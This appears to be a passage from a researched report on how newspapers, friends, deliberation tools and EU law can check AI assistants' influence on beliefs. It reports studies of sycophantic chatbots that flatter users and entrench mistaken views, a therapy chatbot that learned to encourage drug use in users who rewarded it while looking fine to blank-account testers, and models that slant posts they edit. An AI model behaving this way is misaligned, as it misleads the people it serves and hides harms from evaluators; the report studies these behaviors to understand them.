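There is some reason to expect a fairly low correlation between chatbots' errors on such questions, because most of the errors came from retrieving the wrong page and the chatbots searched different pools of sources. One chatbot may well find the article that another missed.

For other kinds of question, assistants are more likely to make the same errors. If only one reporter attended the council meeting and she misheard the accident figure, four assistants might cite four different websites that all copied her article. The loss of small publishers would make this more common, because assistants would have fewer original reports to draw on.

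Users' own mistakes are another common cause of error. Suzgun and colleagues rewrote some questions to include a subtle falsehood, as someone who misremembered a story might. Chatbots that had scored 88 to 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19 and 70% on these, and the one most prone to accepting the falsehood did so 64% of the time. A man who asks two assistants why the council closed the library, when it only shortened the opening hours, may get two explanations of a closure that never happened, so he would do better to ask whether the library had closed.

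The formula also misses a constant slant that all the assistants share. Suppose every assistant overstates the benefits of a policy by five points on every question, and their other errors are random. Correlation measures whether errors rise and fall together, so it could be zero, and the table would count ten assistants as ten independent opinions. Averaging their answers would not remove the five-point slant, and only a source without it could reveal it.

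Newspapers are not perfectly independent either, so it would be unfair to require that of assistants. Carragher and Carley found that the events covered by two sites with the same owner overlapped about 20 times as much as when owners were shuffled at random. After a site changed hands, it usually moved toward its new owner's coverage. Within six months, 54% of acquired sites had lost editorial independence by their measure, compared with 26% of similar unsold sites. A reader who compares two papers from one chain may get little more than one opinion.

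Newspapers could also become less independent of assistants if their reporters use AI. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers by Russell and colleagues, who found that about 9% of new articles were partly or wholly AI-generated, usually without disclosure. That figure does not show how often AI supplied the facts and how often it only edited the wording.

### Using an assistant to check everything else

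Assistants need outside checks, but optimists argue that they can also check other sources, and more patiently than any newspaper. Judging a source's reliability ranks high among the news uses of chatbots in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. In a country whose government controls the newspapers, an assistant from a foreign company may be the most independent source a person has.

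Assistants can also talk people out of false beliefs. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes an experiment by David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues in which chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. This suggests that the arguments persuaded people, rather than a special trust in machines. The result is encouraging because people who believe a conspiracy theory may have friends and favorite websites that all agree with them, while an assistant will discuss their particular evidence for as long as they like.

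ChatGPT also corrected many people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on economic misconceptions. Among those not warned about bias, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.2 points on a 0-to-4 scale. About a third gave it up completely.

In both experiments, researchers had set the chatbots to argue for the accurate view. In ordinary conversations, an assistant may follow the user's lead instead, as Claude did with the users who took up conspiracy theories with its encouragement. The experiments show that assistants can correct people, but which views they encourage depends on their training and instructions.

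*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people learn to check claims for themselves when an AI system helps them. The team built a fact-checking assistant and tested it on 961 Americans. Some participants explored evidence with the assistant's guidance, some received its verdict with supporting sources, some searched on their own, and a comparison group read unrelated news. Ten days later, everyone who returned judged new claims without any tool. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

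| What participants did | Straight afterwards | New claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Explored evidence with the assistant | 83.5 | 58.7 |
| Read the assistant's verdict | 84.0 | 60.8 |
| Searched for themselves | 73.2 | 77.1 |
| Read unrelated news | 59.1 | 61.4 |

The assistant helped people a great deal while they were using it. Ten days later, they judged new claims no better than people who had read unrelated news. Even on the original claims, their accuracy had fallen from about 85% to 58%. People who used guided exploration, which the researchers had designed to teach the method, retained no more skill than those who read a verdict.

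The high score for people who searched by themselves is much less reliable. Churina and colleagues recruited that group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and only 46% returned, compared with 67 to 75% of the other groups. The group did better on new claims with no tool than it had done earlier with the whole web available, which suggests that the more capable members came back. They had also been free to use any tools, possibly including chatbots. Churina and colleagues also cite earlier research in which searching increased belief in false claims.

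The comparison between the assistant and unrelated news is stronger, because the researchers did assign those groups at random. The lack of lasting skill might not matter if the assistant is always available, just as few people worry that a calculator hasn't taught them long division. But a person can check one calculator against another and expect the same answer, which she can't expect of assistants. If she suspects that her assistant is misleading her, she needs some ability to weigh evidence without it.

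### Warnings about a biased assistant

Newspapers and other rivals can also warn people about an assistant. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the strongest warning cut persuasion by 28%. It included a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from the other party. A milder warning, which said only that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed toward that party, cut persuasion by 23%. Both worked significantly better than a notice that AI models have some general bias that their developers try to correct. A vague disclaimer at the bottom of a chat window may therefore do little.

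People who got the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, although the researchers had wondered whether distrusting the chatbot would make them stop paying attention. That response is roughly what one would want if the chatbot had been misleading them, but ChatGPT was defending the mainstream view among economists, and the warning reduced the share of people who completely abandoned their misconception from 34% to 22%.

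A warning about a whole company applies to its assistant's good answers as well as its misleading ones. Suppose an assistant misleads people on one topic in ten, and a warning makes it equally less persuasive on all of them. The warning then weakens nine good answers for every misleading one. A newspaper could do better by telling readers which topics are slanted and what the assistant leaves out, provided somebody has tested the assistant.

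Outside researchers can do some of that testing without a company's permission. Xu and colleagues queried Google tens of thousands of times, and Suzgun and colleagues questioned six commercial chatbots in parallel. Such testing is easier than studying a social media feed, which differs for every user, but it gets harder as assistants remember more about their users. Xu and colleagues used a fresh browser with no history for every search, so they could not have seen answers tailored to a particular person. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model misbehaved mainly with the few users who rewarded it, so a tester with a blank account might have seen nothing wrong.

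### When the assistant can prove itself wrong

An assistant that corrects a newspaper is a check on the newspaper. It is also a check on itself if it points the user to evidence that could contradict its answer and the user looks at that evidence.

Suppose a man reads in a newspaper that coffee prevents heart disease and asks his assistant if this is true. If the assistant replies that the claim is exaggerated and he checks no further, he has replaced one authority with another. If it links to the medical trial and he reads the results, he can find out whether the newspaper or the assistant was wrong. A link he doesn't open gives him no such protection and can make matters worse. Aral and colleagues cite an experiment in which references made people trust AI answers more, even when the references were wrong or invented.

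Aral and colleagues recommend that AI companies link each claim in an answer to the exact passage that supports it. This would make it much easier to spot the roughly one claim in 25 that conflicts with its source, but it would not reveal a trial that the assistant never mentioned. To find that trial, the man would have to search elsewhere or ask the assistant for the best evidence against its answer. An honest assistant might do this very well, but one with a hidden slant could give him weak counterevidence and leave him more convinced of the original answer.

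The conflict is sharpest when the subject is the assistant itself. If a newspaper reports that ChatGPT favors one political party, a reader might ask ChatGPT whether the report is reliable, but ChatGPT would then be assessing a claim about its own bias. An assistant from another company would be better, unless it has the same slant. The newspaper's own examples would be better still, because the reader could type the questions into ChatGPT and compare the answers herself.

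## Friends, family and colleagues

A woman who never compares her assistant's answers with a newspaper may still mention them to her sister, who can disagree. The sister also remembers how the woman used to talk about her job, her marriage or her neighbors, so she may notice changes in the woman's attitudes that a newspaper couldn't report.

In *Personal Influence* (1955), the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld described how personal contacts filter the mass media. They asked about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, what had led to recent changes in their shopping, their clothes, the films they saw or their views on public affairs. The women often gave more weight to people they knew than to newspapers, magazines or radio. Katz and Lazarsfeld concluded that media influence often travels in two steps, first to people who follow a subject closely and then from them to others through conversation.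 Their evidence depended on the women's memories, and people may forget an advertisement more easily than a talk with a friend.

Friends, family and colleagues can correct a person's mistake only if the subject comes up, they know or believe something different, and they are willing to say so. A friend who read the same mistaken article will repeat its mistake.

AI assistants could weaken this check by replacing conversations, because someone who asks an assistant instead of a friend doesn't hear the friend's objections. Even if people talk to each other as much as before, AI systems could weaken the check by drafting, rewriting or explaining what friends say to each other.

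### Asking an assistant instead of a friend

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared advice from 11 language models with advice from people. They took 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by writers the community had found at fault. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's past or planned actions 48% more often than people did.

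The people in this comparison were strangers, who lose nothing by telling someone he was selfish. Friends may be gentler, so the gap between an assistant and a friend could be smaller than the one measured here. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used paid online workers for the comparison, who were also strangers.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested how this agreement affects the person who receives it. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where most people would have blamed them, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it over eight rounds of live chat with an agreeable or a critical AI. The table gives the difference between the two groups on seven-point scales.

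| Experiment | Belief in being right, after agreement | Willingness to repair the relationship, after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labeled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. The replies that agreed with participants were less likely to mention how the other person might see things.

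Participants still rated the agreeable AI's replies as better, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to come back to it, and many described it as objective or fair. They trusted a reply less when it was labelled as written by an AI, but it swayed them about as much.

These experiments only compared an agreeing AI to a disapproving one, so they can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They also measured intentions straight after the exchange, and we don't know how many participants later apologised to anyone. Still, an apology usually starts a conversation in which the person hears the other side. An agreeable assistant may therefore replace a conversation with a friend and also discourage one with the person who could best explain what went wrong.

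### Why agreement raises confidence

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that flattery can mislead even people who reason perfectly well, if they don't realise that the assistant chose its examples to fit what they had said.

Suppose 100 people wonder why a local shop closed, and the evidence so far makes high rent 60% likely and bad management 40% likely. Sixty people tell an assistant they suspect the rent, and forty say they suspect the management. The assistant gives each person examples they would expect to see if their theory were true. They all treat the examples as fresh evidence and update their beliefs correctly. After enough examples, everyone is almost certain of the theory they first suspected. The group's average belief in the rent theory is still 60%, whichever theory is true. Examples drawn from what really happened would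 have brought nearly all 100 people to the right answer.

Batista and Griffiths proved the general version of this result and tested it with a number puzzle. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to guess the rule. In such puzzles, many people first think the numbers go up by two, but the rule was only that all three are even. Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, said how confident they were and received a new sequence from a chatbot.

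| How the chatbot chose new sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No instructions on sequences, but told to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as one told to confirm people's guesses, and it raised their confidence by a similar amount. More people dropped out of the group given random sequences than out of the other groups, which may have inflated that group's success rate somewhat, but a fivefold gap is too large for dropout to explain.

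People did better with the random list than even with the sequences chosen to contradict them. This suggests that friends can be useful without trying to correct anyone. A colleague who talks about her own experience doesn't choose her examples to suit the listener's theory, so what she says is closer to the random list than to the agreeable chatbot. This is an extrapolation from a five-minute puzzle, and it wouldn't hold for friends whose experiences are all alike.

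### Reported cases of delusion

Cheng and colleagues cite news reports that link agreeable chatbots to delusions, self-harm and suicide, including a *New York Times* article by Kashmir Hill in June 2025 and coverage of a lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's death. Batista and Griffiths mention users who became convinced, during conversations lasting hours or days, that they had made a great discovery.

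These are case reports, and a lawsuit gives one side's allegations. They are a good reason to investigate, but they don't show how common such episodes are or whether the person would have become deluded anyway. Someone who is developing a delusion may turn to a chatbot because friends have started to object, in which case the loss of contact came first. Even then, the conversations may have made the delusion worse, since nobody else was left to question it.

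The puzzle experiment offers a mechanism that could contribute to such cases, and it works in people with no sign of illness. But a wrong guess about three numbers is very different from a delusion. Researchers would need medical histories and dated transcripts to determine whether the belief, the isolation or the heavy chatbot use began first.

### Does using an assistant reduce human contact?

The best evidence comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. Software blocked more than thirty assistants for two weeks in one randomly chosen group and for a single day in the other.

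Compared with the one-day group, people who went two weeks without AI became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and met others in person more often (by 0.18). Both effects are small. The gap in daily social contact widened over the two weeks. Time spent working, mood and general well-being did not change detectably.

Few of these people had been using ChatGPT for company, and 84% used it most often for productivity. When asked afterwards about their social lives, 42% of the two-week group described little or no change. About 8% said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. Practical questions can matter for this check because they start conversations. A man who asks a colleague for help with a spreadsheet may go on to tell her what he thinks of the new manager and learn that she disagrees.

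How much people's loneliness fell did not depend on how many hours a day they reported using AI, so the results do not support the simple claim that heavier use means less human contact. Loneliness did fall more among people with older ChatGPT accounts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant becomes part of a person's routine over time, so removing it changes more.

Participants knew they were giving something up, and some may have made a special effort to see people. In a survey two weeks after the experiment, the longer group was still less lonely. But only 76% of that group and 66% of the other answered, so the respondents may not represent all participants.

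*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks with people who played word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect on their relationships. After one week and after two weeks, the chatbot users felt more desire to connect with other people.

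The two results are compatible. Ten minutes a day with an assistant can displace nothing else in a person's life, whereas someone who gives up a long-standing habit of using one has to take her questions elsewhere. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is also somewhat encouraging, because people who lost their assistant turned to others within days. But they still had others to turn to, which may not be true of someone who has relied on an assistant for ten years, or of those heavily dependent users of Claude whose other support had already collapsed. Neither experiment recorded whether friends changed anyone's mind.

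### When AI edits the conversation

Friends who keep talking can still learn less from each other than they otherwise would. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their opinions on political issues. An AI model then wrote its own version from each person's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the person could edit it until it reflected their views. More than 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

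Readers rated writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when AI had helped them. The AI versions also expressed more hope and less anger. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT changed readers' impressions in the same directions on nearly every measure. The distortion shrank by roughly half when the model started from the writer's full paragraph.

AI also hid writers' hesitation. Writers who seemed unsure in their own words came across as 18 points more confident with AI, while those who already seemed sure gained less than 3 points. Someone who asks her brother whether to leave her job learns something from his indecision. If an assistant turns his doubts into a firm recommendation, she may give it more weight than he does.

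Writers could have prevented this, but they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time, though most disliked the idea of seeming more extreme. In a follow-up, Röttger and colleagues warned people that AI tends to have this effect, but the warning didn't change how often they edited or which version they chose. It worked better to generate several AI drafts and choose the one predicted to stay closest to the writer's position. This cut the added extremity by 55%, but the share of people who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%, so a company that competes for users would have little reason to adopt it.

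The edited paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than the human ones did, and 2.9 points further where AI had most changed how the writer came across. These findings all come from political paragraphs written by strangers. People writing to friends may edit more carefully, and their friends know them well enough to notice an odd phrase.

AI editing can also favor one side of an issue. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to improve or draft posts while keeping the writer's voice and meaning, then used text classifiers to score each version from "against" to "in favor". Most models shifted posts in a consistent direction on most topics, and models from different developers tended to lean the same way.

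The table shows the share of posts that changed sides altogether, the most visible form of this bias, for one small open model and one OpenAI model.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against → for | Gemma 3 12B: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61% | 0.4% | 19% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 57% | 6% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 32% | 0.2% | 21% | 0.6% |
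| Death penalty | 0.3% | 22% | 2% | 11% |
| Atheism | 1% | 19% | 4% | 2% |

Some of these reversals happened because a model missed a joke. One tweet mocked alarm about melting ice and carried a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Another small model, Ministral, rewrote it as a sincere warning with a hashtag for climate action. A user would probably notice and reject such a reversal, so Tsirtsis and colleagues left reversed posts out of their main analysis. The bias remained among posts that stayed on the same side, and writers are less likely to object to those changes. The classifiers were right about 82% of the time on feminism and 92% on climate change.

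### How small edits add up

A slight change to one post hardly matters. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied what happens when everyone reads edited posts and then writes new ones. They adapted a standard model of how opinions spread, which the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990.

Each person starts with an opinion between 0 (against) and 100 (in favor). In every round, they form a new opinion by averaging their starting opinion with what their neighbors in the network seem to think. The weight they keep on their starting opinion is the anchor, L, and their neighbors get the remaining 1 − L. The AI system sits between the neighbors. It has a neutral point, N, which is the opinion it would leave unchanged, and it pulls every other opinion toward that point with strength s. When a neighbor believes x, others read

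(1 − s)x + sN

Two assumptions make the long-run result easy to work out. Everyone has the same anchor, and everyone has the same total influence on others. If the average starting opinion is A, the average then settles at the value a that satisfies

a = LA + (1 − L)[(1 − s)a + sN]

Solving for a gives a weighted average of A and N, in which the AI's weight is

(1 − L)s / (L + (1 − L)s)

The table uses an anchor of 0.3, the average value in Tsirtsis and colleagues' main simulations.

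| Strength of the pull (s) | AI's weight in a single message | AI's weight in the long-run average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 54% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% |

The last row is a limiting case in which messages contain none of their writers' opinions. The AI's weight is still only 70%, because people keep 30% of the weight on their initial opinions.

Repetition amplifies the effect of light editing the most. If a population's average opinion is 40 and an AI has a neutral point of 80 and a strength of 0.1, editing everyone's posts once makes the average opinion look like 44. People who read those posts move to an average of 42.8. They write new posts, which the AI raises to 46.5, and the average moves to 44.6. It settles near 47.6, a shift almost twice as large as the first round of editing produced in the posts. Throughout, people see no opinions labeled as the AI's,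 only posts from friends who all seem a little more in favor than they really are.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users, assuming that 60% of them used Gemma to edit their posts. These simulations used the measured biases instead of a constant pull. Average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the average bias from editing people's starting opinions once. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favored the smaller side.

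The 8.9 figure is the top of a range and depends on people being easily led. In the simple formula, amplification cannot exceed (1 − L)/L, where L is the anchor. An anchor of 0.3 gives a limit of 2.3, and reaching 8.9 would take an anchor of about 0.1. The simulation need not follow the formula, but its shifts also grew as people became less stubborn. With an anchor of 0.7 and light editing, the AI's long-run weight would be only 4%. The network and the editing biases came from real data, but the people were simulated, and no one has yet measured such a shift on a live platform.

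### Testing the model's assumptions

The formula assumes the AI edits all communication, but friends also talk in person. If only one message in five passes through the AI, the average editing strength falls from 0.1 to 0.02, and the AI's long-run weight falls from 19% to under 5%. Unedited conversation therefore protects people from the AI's influence even when they never discuss AI. This strongly supports the optimists' view, as long as what people say in person did not itself come from an assistant.

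In the basic model, the anchor never moves. In real life, children get many of their starting opinions from adults whose views have already shifted. If each generation in the example began where the last one ended, the average would rise from 40 to 47.6 in the first generation and reach about 66 after five. Over enough generations, it would approach the AI's neutral point however light the editing was. Real events work against this shift, because people who live near a new power station learn things about it that no edited post can change. The model leaves out newspapers and personal experience, and Tsirtsis and colleagues list traditional media and outside events among the factors that future work should add.

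In an extended version of the model, a person's anchor to her starting opinion weakened as her neighbors moved further from it. The average then moved less in the AI's direction, although one might expect a weaker anchor to increase the AI's influence. The same version also let people with stronger opinions become less likely to use AI for their posts, which made the average move further in the AI's direction. Modest changes in behavior can therefore alter the result in ways the simple formula would not predict.

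The model also includes only one AI. Suppose half the population uses an assistant with a neutral point of 80 and the other half uses one with a neutral point of 20, both with a strength of 0.1. The assistants' combined weight is still 19%, but together they pull the average toward 50, so it moves from 40 to about 42 instead of 47.6. Competing assistants would protect people this way only if their leanings differed, and the models in this study mostly leaned in similar directions.

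However, an audit of X suggests that a company can change the direction. X has a button that asks Grok, Elon Musk's AI model, to explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran X's published instructions for this feature on 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life, and collected 1,170 statements from Grok. These statements supported the writer's side about 24 percentage points more often when the post was pro-life. They contradicted the writer's side 10% of the time when the post was pro-choice and 4% when it was pro-life.

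The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Without the guideline to challenge "mainstream narratives if necessary", neither of Grok's biases was statistically significant. A single line of instructions could therefore bias the explanations that people read beneath their friends' posts. Gemma's edits had moved abortion posts the other way, toward the pro-choice side. The audit covered one topic, used posts from 2016, and relied on another AI model to classify Grok's statements.

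Finally, the formula assumes that AI pulls all opinions toward one point, which brings people closer together. Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made writers seem more extreme. If it pushes supporters and opponents toward opposite extremes by equal amounts, each side would get an exaggerated picture of the other, and a person's friends would be worse guides to what the other side thinks. Average opinion might not move at all, so measuring it could miss this distortion.

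### One AI label and many judgments

People also learn by seeing what others decide, for example when a news story has hundreds of approving comments. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when everyone who comments has seen the same AI label marking the story as true or false.

Suppose each person's own impression is right 70% of the time and the label is right 85% of the time, and everyone knows this. The first reader thinks a story is true, but it is labeled false. The label is more likely to be right, so she marks the story false. The second reader sees the label and her judgment. He knows she would have followed the label whatever she thought, so he learns nothing new from her judgment and follows the label too. After 50 readers, the story has 50 matching judgments, all based on one piece of evidence, the label. Economists call this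 an information cascade.

If people instead give the label less weight than their own impression, their early judgments reveal what they actually think, and the crowd can overrule the AI. By Lu and colleagues' formulas, this crowd ends up right 89% of the time when the label is right and 62% of the time when the label is wrong. A crowd that always follows the label is right whenever the label is right and wrong whenever it is wrong. With a label that is 85% accurate, both crowds are right about 85% of the time overall, but only the more skeptical one can recover from the AI's mistakes. With a much more accurate label, people would do better to follow it.

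Lu and colleagues compared this theory with an earlier experiment in which groups of 11 people judged news stories one after another. Participants alone were right about 52% of the time and the AI was right 75% of the time, so perfectly rational people would have copied the AI. The average participant gave the AI about half the weight of their own impression, but as much as the judgments of three to six other people. About a fifth gave it at least as much weight as their own impression. When the AI was wrong, groups that saw its label reached the right answer well under half the time, while groups without a label did so about 54% of the time.

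In simulations with a mixed crowd and a fairly accurate AI, giving different people different AI labels raised the share of stories the crowd judged correctly from 85% to 99%. But the errors in the simulated labels were unrelated to each other. Real assistants make some of the same errors, so the benefit would be smaller.

### Using AI to help people deliberate

An AI system that people communicate through can also help them understand each other. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI could extend organised deliberation, in which people study an issue and discuss it under fair rules, from a few hundred participants to many thousands. They cite research in which participants in such discussions learned more about the issue, adopted more moderate views and became less hostile to the other side. Citizens' assemblies usually have only 50 to 200 members because they need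 venues, trained facilitators and careful selection. AI systems could translate, summarise thousands of comments, encourage people to reflect before they post and discourage abuse, at little extra cost per person.

Two studies offer some direct evidence that this can work. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues trained a model to draft statements that people with differing opinions could endorse, and reported in *Science* in 2024 that participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues tested an assistant that suggested more considerate wording during online conversations about gun control. People whose partners used it rated the conversations more highly, and opinions on gun policy did not shift systematically. AI can therefore change the tone of a conversation without moving people toward its own position, at least when its designers aim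 for that.

Researchers set up the discussions in these experiments, but most AI editing happens in ordinary messages, with tools that companies build to please the writer. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that users may prefer validation to challenge, and want developers to judge deliberation systems by the quality of discussion rather than by engagement. They also warn that AI summaries tend to underrepresent minority views, and that people often treat related sources as independent.

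An assembly whose members all read the same AI summary would be exposed to both problems. Its organisers could reduce the risk by having models from different developers summarise the same comments, showing members where the summaries differ, and giving them time to talk without AI.

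## Regulation

Law can protect people who can't inspect their assistant's training, including those who don't suspect that the assistant is changing their views. A government can ban a practice, demand a developer's internal test results, stop a dominant company from shutting out rivals, and fine a company on behalf of people who never complained.

These powers work best against a harm that someone can identify, such as a fraud with a victim and a date. They are less suited to a slow change in what millions of people think about immigration, because it has no identifiable victim or date and some of those people may have changed their minds for good reasons.

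Three European Union laws are relevant to AI assistants. The AI Act covers AI systems and the models behind them, the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms and search engines, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest technology companies can treat competitors. In the United States, much of the regulation has come from states and courts.

### The EU ban on manipulation

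Article 5 of the AI Act bans manipulative AI systems, and it applies both to companies that supply them and to organisations that use them. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

- Someone has put the system on the market or into use.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
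- Those techniques aim to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or have that effect, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission's reading is that a system can break the ban even if nobody meant it to manipulate anyone, for instance because it learned to game the human ratings in its training, although the word "purposefully" seems to exempt accidents. Williams and colleagues produced a very similar case, a therapy chatbot that learned to encourage drug use in the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it. Authorities normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the group, which could hide harm to so few people, but the guidelines let them consider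 particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised. A real product that behaved like that chatbot would probably meet all four conditions.

A gradual change in opinion probably would not fall under the ban. The Commission excludes minor influence and lawful persuasion, and it wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are high. The main harms it recognises are physical, psychological, financial and economic, though wider damage to society can add to them. Suppose an assistant trained on approval slowly makes a man more hostile to immigration, and he votes differently as a result. He has lost no money and his health is fine, so a regulator would struggle to identify a significant harm, even if a million other people changed in the same way.

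The guidelines recognise that psychological harm can build up over time, so an assistant that gradually made a lonely user dependent on it could break the ban if the dependence did serious damage. However, optimising for engagement is not illegal in itself. The law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists companion systems designed to increase engagement as unlikely to cause significant harm, provided they don't manipulate or deceive.

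A developer also has a defence if it took suitable precautions and the manipulation was incidental. This defence rewards companies for testing their products, but standard tests often missed the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues found.

### Duties for the largest models

The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, to document how they train and test them. Developers of models with "systemic risk", generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

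Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Signatories must always examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and "harmful manipulation". The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. It gives particular attention to long conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect.

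This comes closer to covering AI shaping than the ban does, because it applies to beliefs as well as decisions and requires companies to look for the danger in advance. A developer could argue that a political leaning nobody chose is not "strategic", although the code lists a model's own tendency to manipulate as a possible source of risk. The dispute matters because developers carry out the assessments themselves. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, described discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" for checking compliance (European Commission (2026)).

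The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026), though Tsirtsis and colleagues call it "not yet in force". Its parts apply from different dates.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans, including the ban on manipulation | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Telling users that a chatbot is an AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
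| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale by August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, including systems intended to influence elections | 2 December 2027 |

The description fits only the rules in the last row, which EU lawmakers postponed in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Enforcement of the model rules began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a tool for public complaints and another for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool may matter more here, because an employee can know about a training method whose effects no user has noticed.

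### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". By January 2027 OpenAI must begin assessing and reducing the risks its service creates, including those to elections, fundamental rights and mental well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 6% of global revenue.

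The designation may not cover everything people do with ChatGPT. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that it rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, while ordinary chat often doesn't search the web. The new duties apply when a man asks whether rent control works and ChatGPT looks up the answer. It is less clear whether they apply when he asks whether to leave his wife and ChatGPT answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess chat anyway, as a system related to search. If they are wrong, the DSA would not cover the personal advice on which some people depend most.

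The designation also requires independent audits and gives outside researchers new rights to data. Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and others can use data that is publicly accessible on the service. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group, is using the right to request internal data to investigate whether Google's AI summaries harm media pluralism by taking readers away from news sites.

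This access could help fill the largest gap in the evidence on AI shaping. Researchers might obtain records of how OpenAI changed ChatGPT in response to users' ratings, then survey volunteers before and after each change. They would still need volunteers willing to answer questions for months and a comparison group that did not receive the change.

### Does EU law cover biased editing?

Tsirtsis and colleagues found that AI models often slant people's posts when editing them, and argue that EU law largely fails to address this. They doubt that biased editing is serious enough to count as a systemic risk under the AI Act, or that judges would treat it as one under the Digital Services Act. The AI Act's election rules cover systems intended to influence voting, and a tool for polishing posts isn't intended to do that. The Act's labelling rule for text applies mainly to publications that inform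 the public about matters of public interest.

Their point about elections fits the wording of the Act, and the labelling rules may protect people even less than they suggest. The duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text has an exception for tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user wrote. A light edit that nudges a post toward one side could easily fall under that exception. Labels might not help much either, since advice labelled as AI swayed people about as much as advice without that label in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

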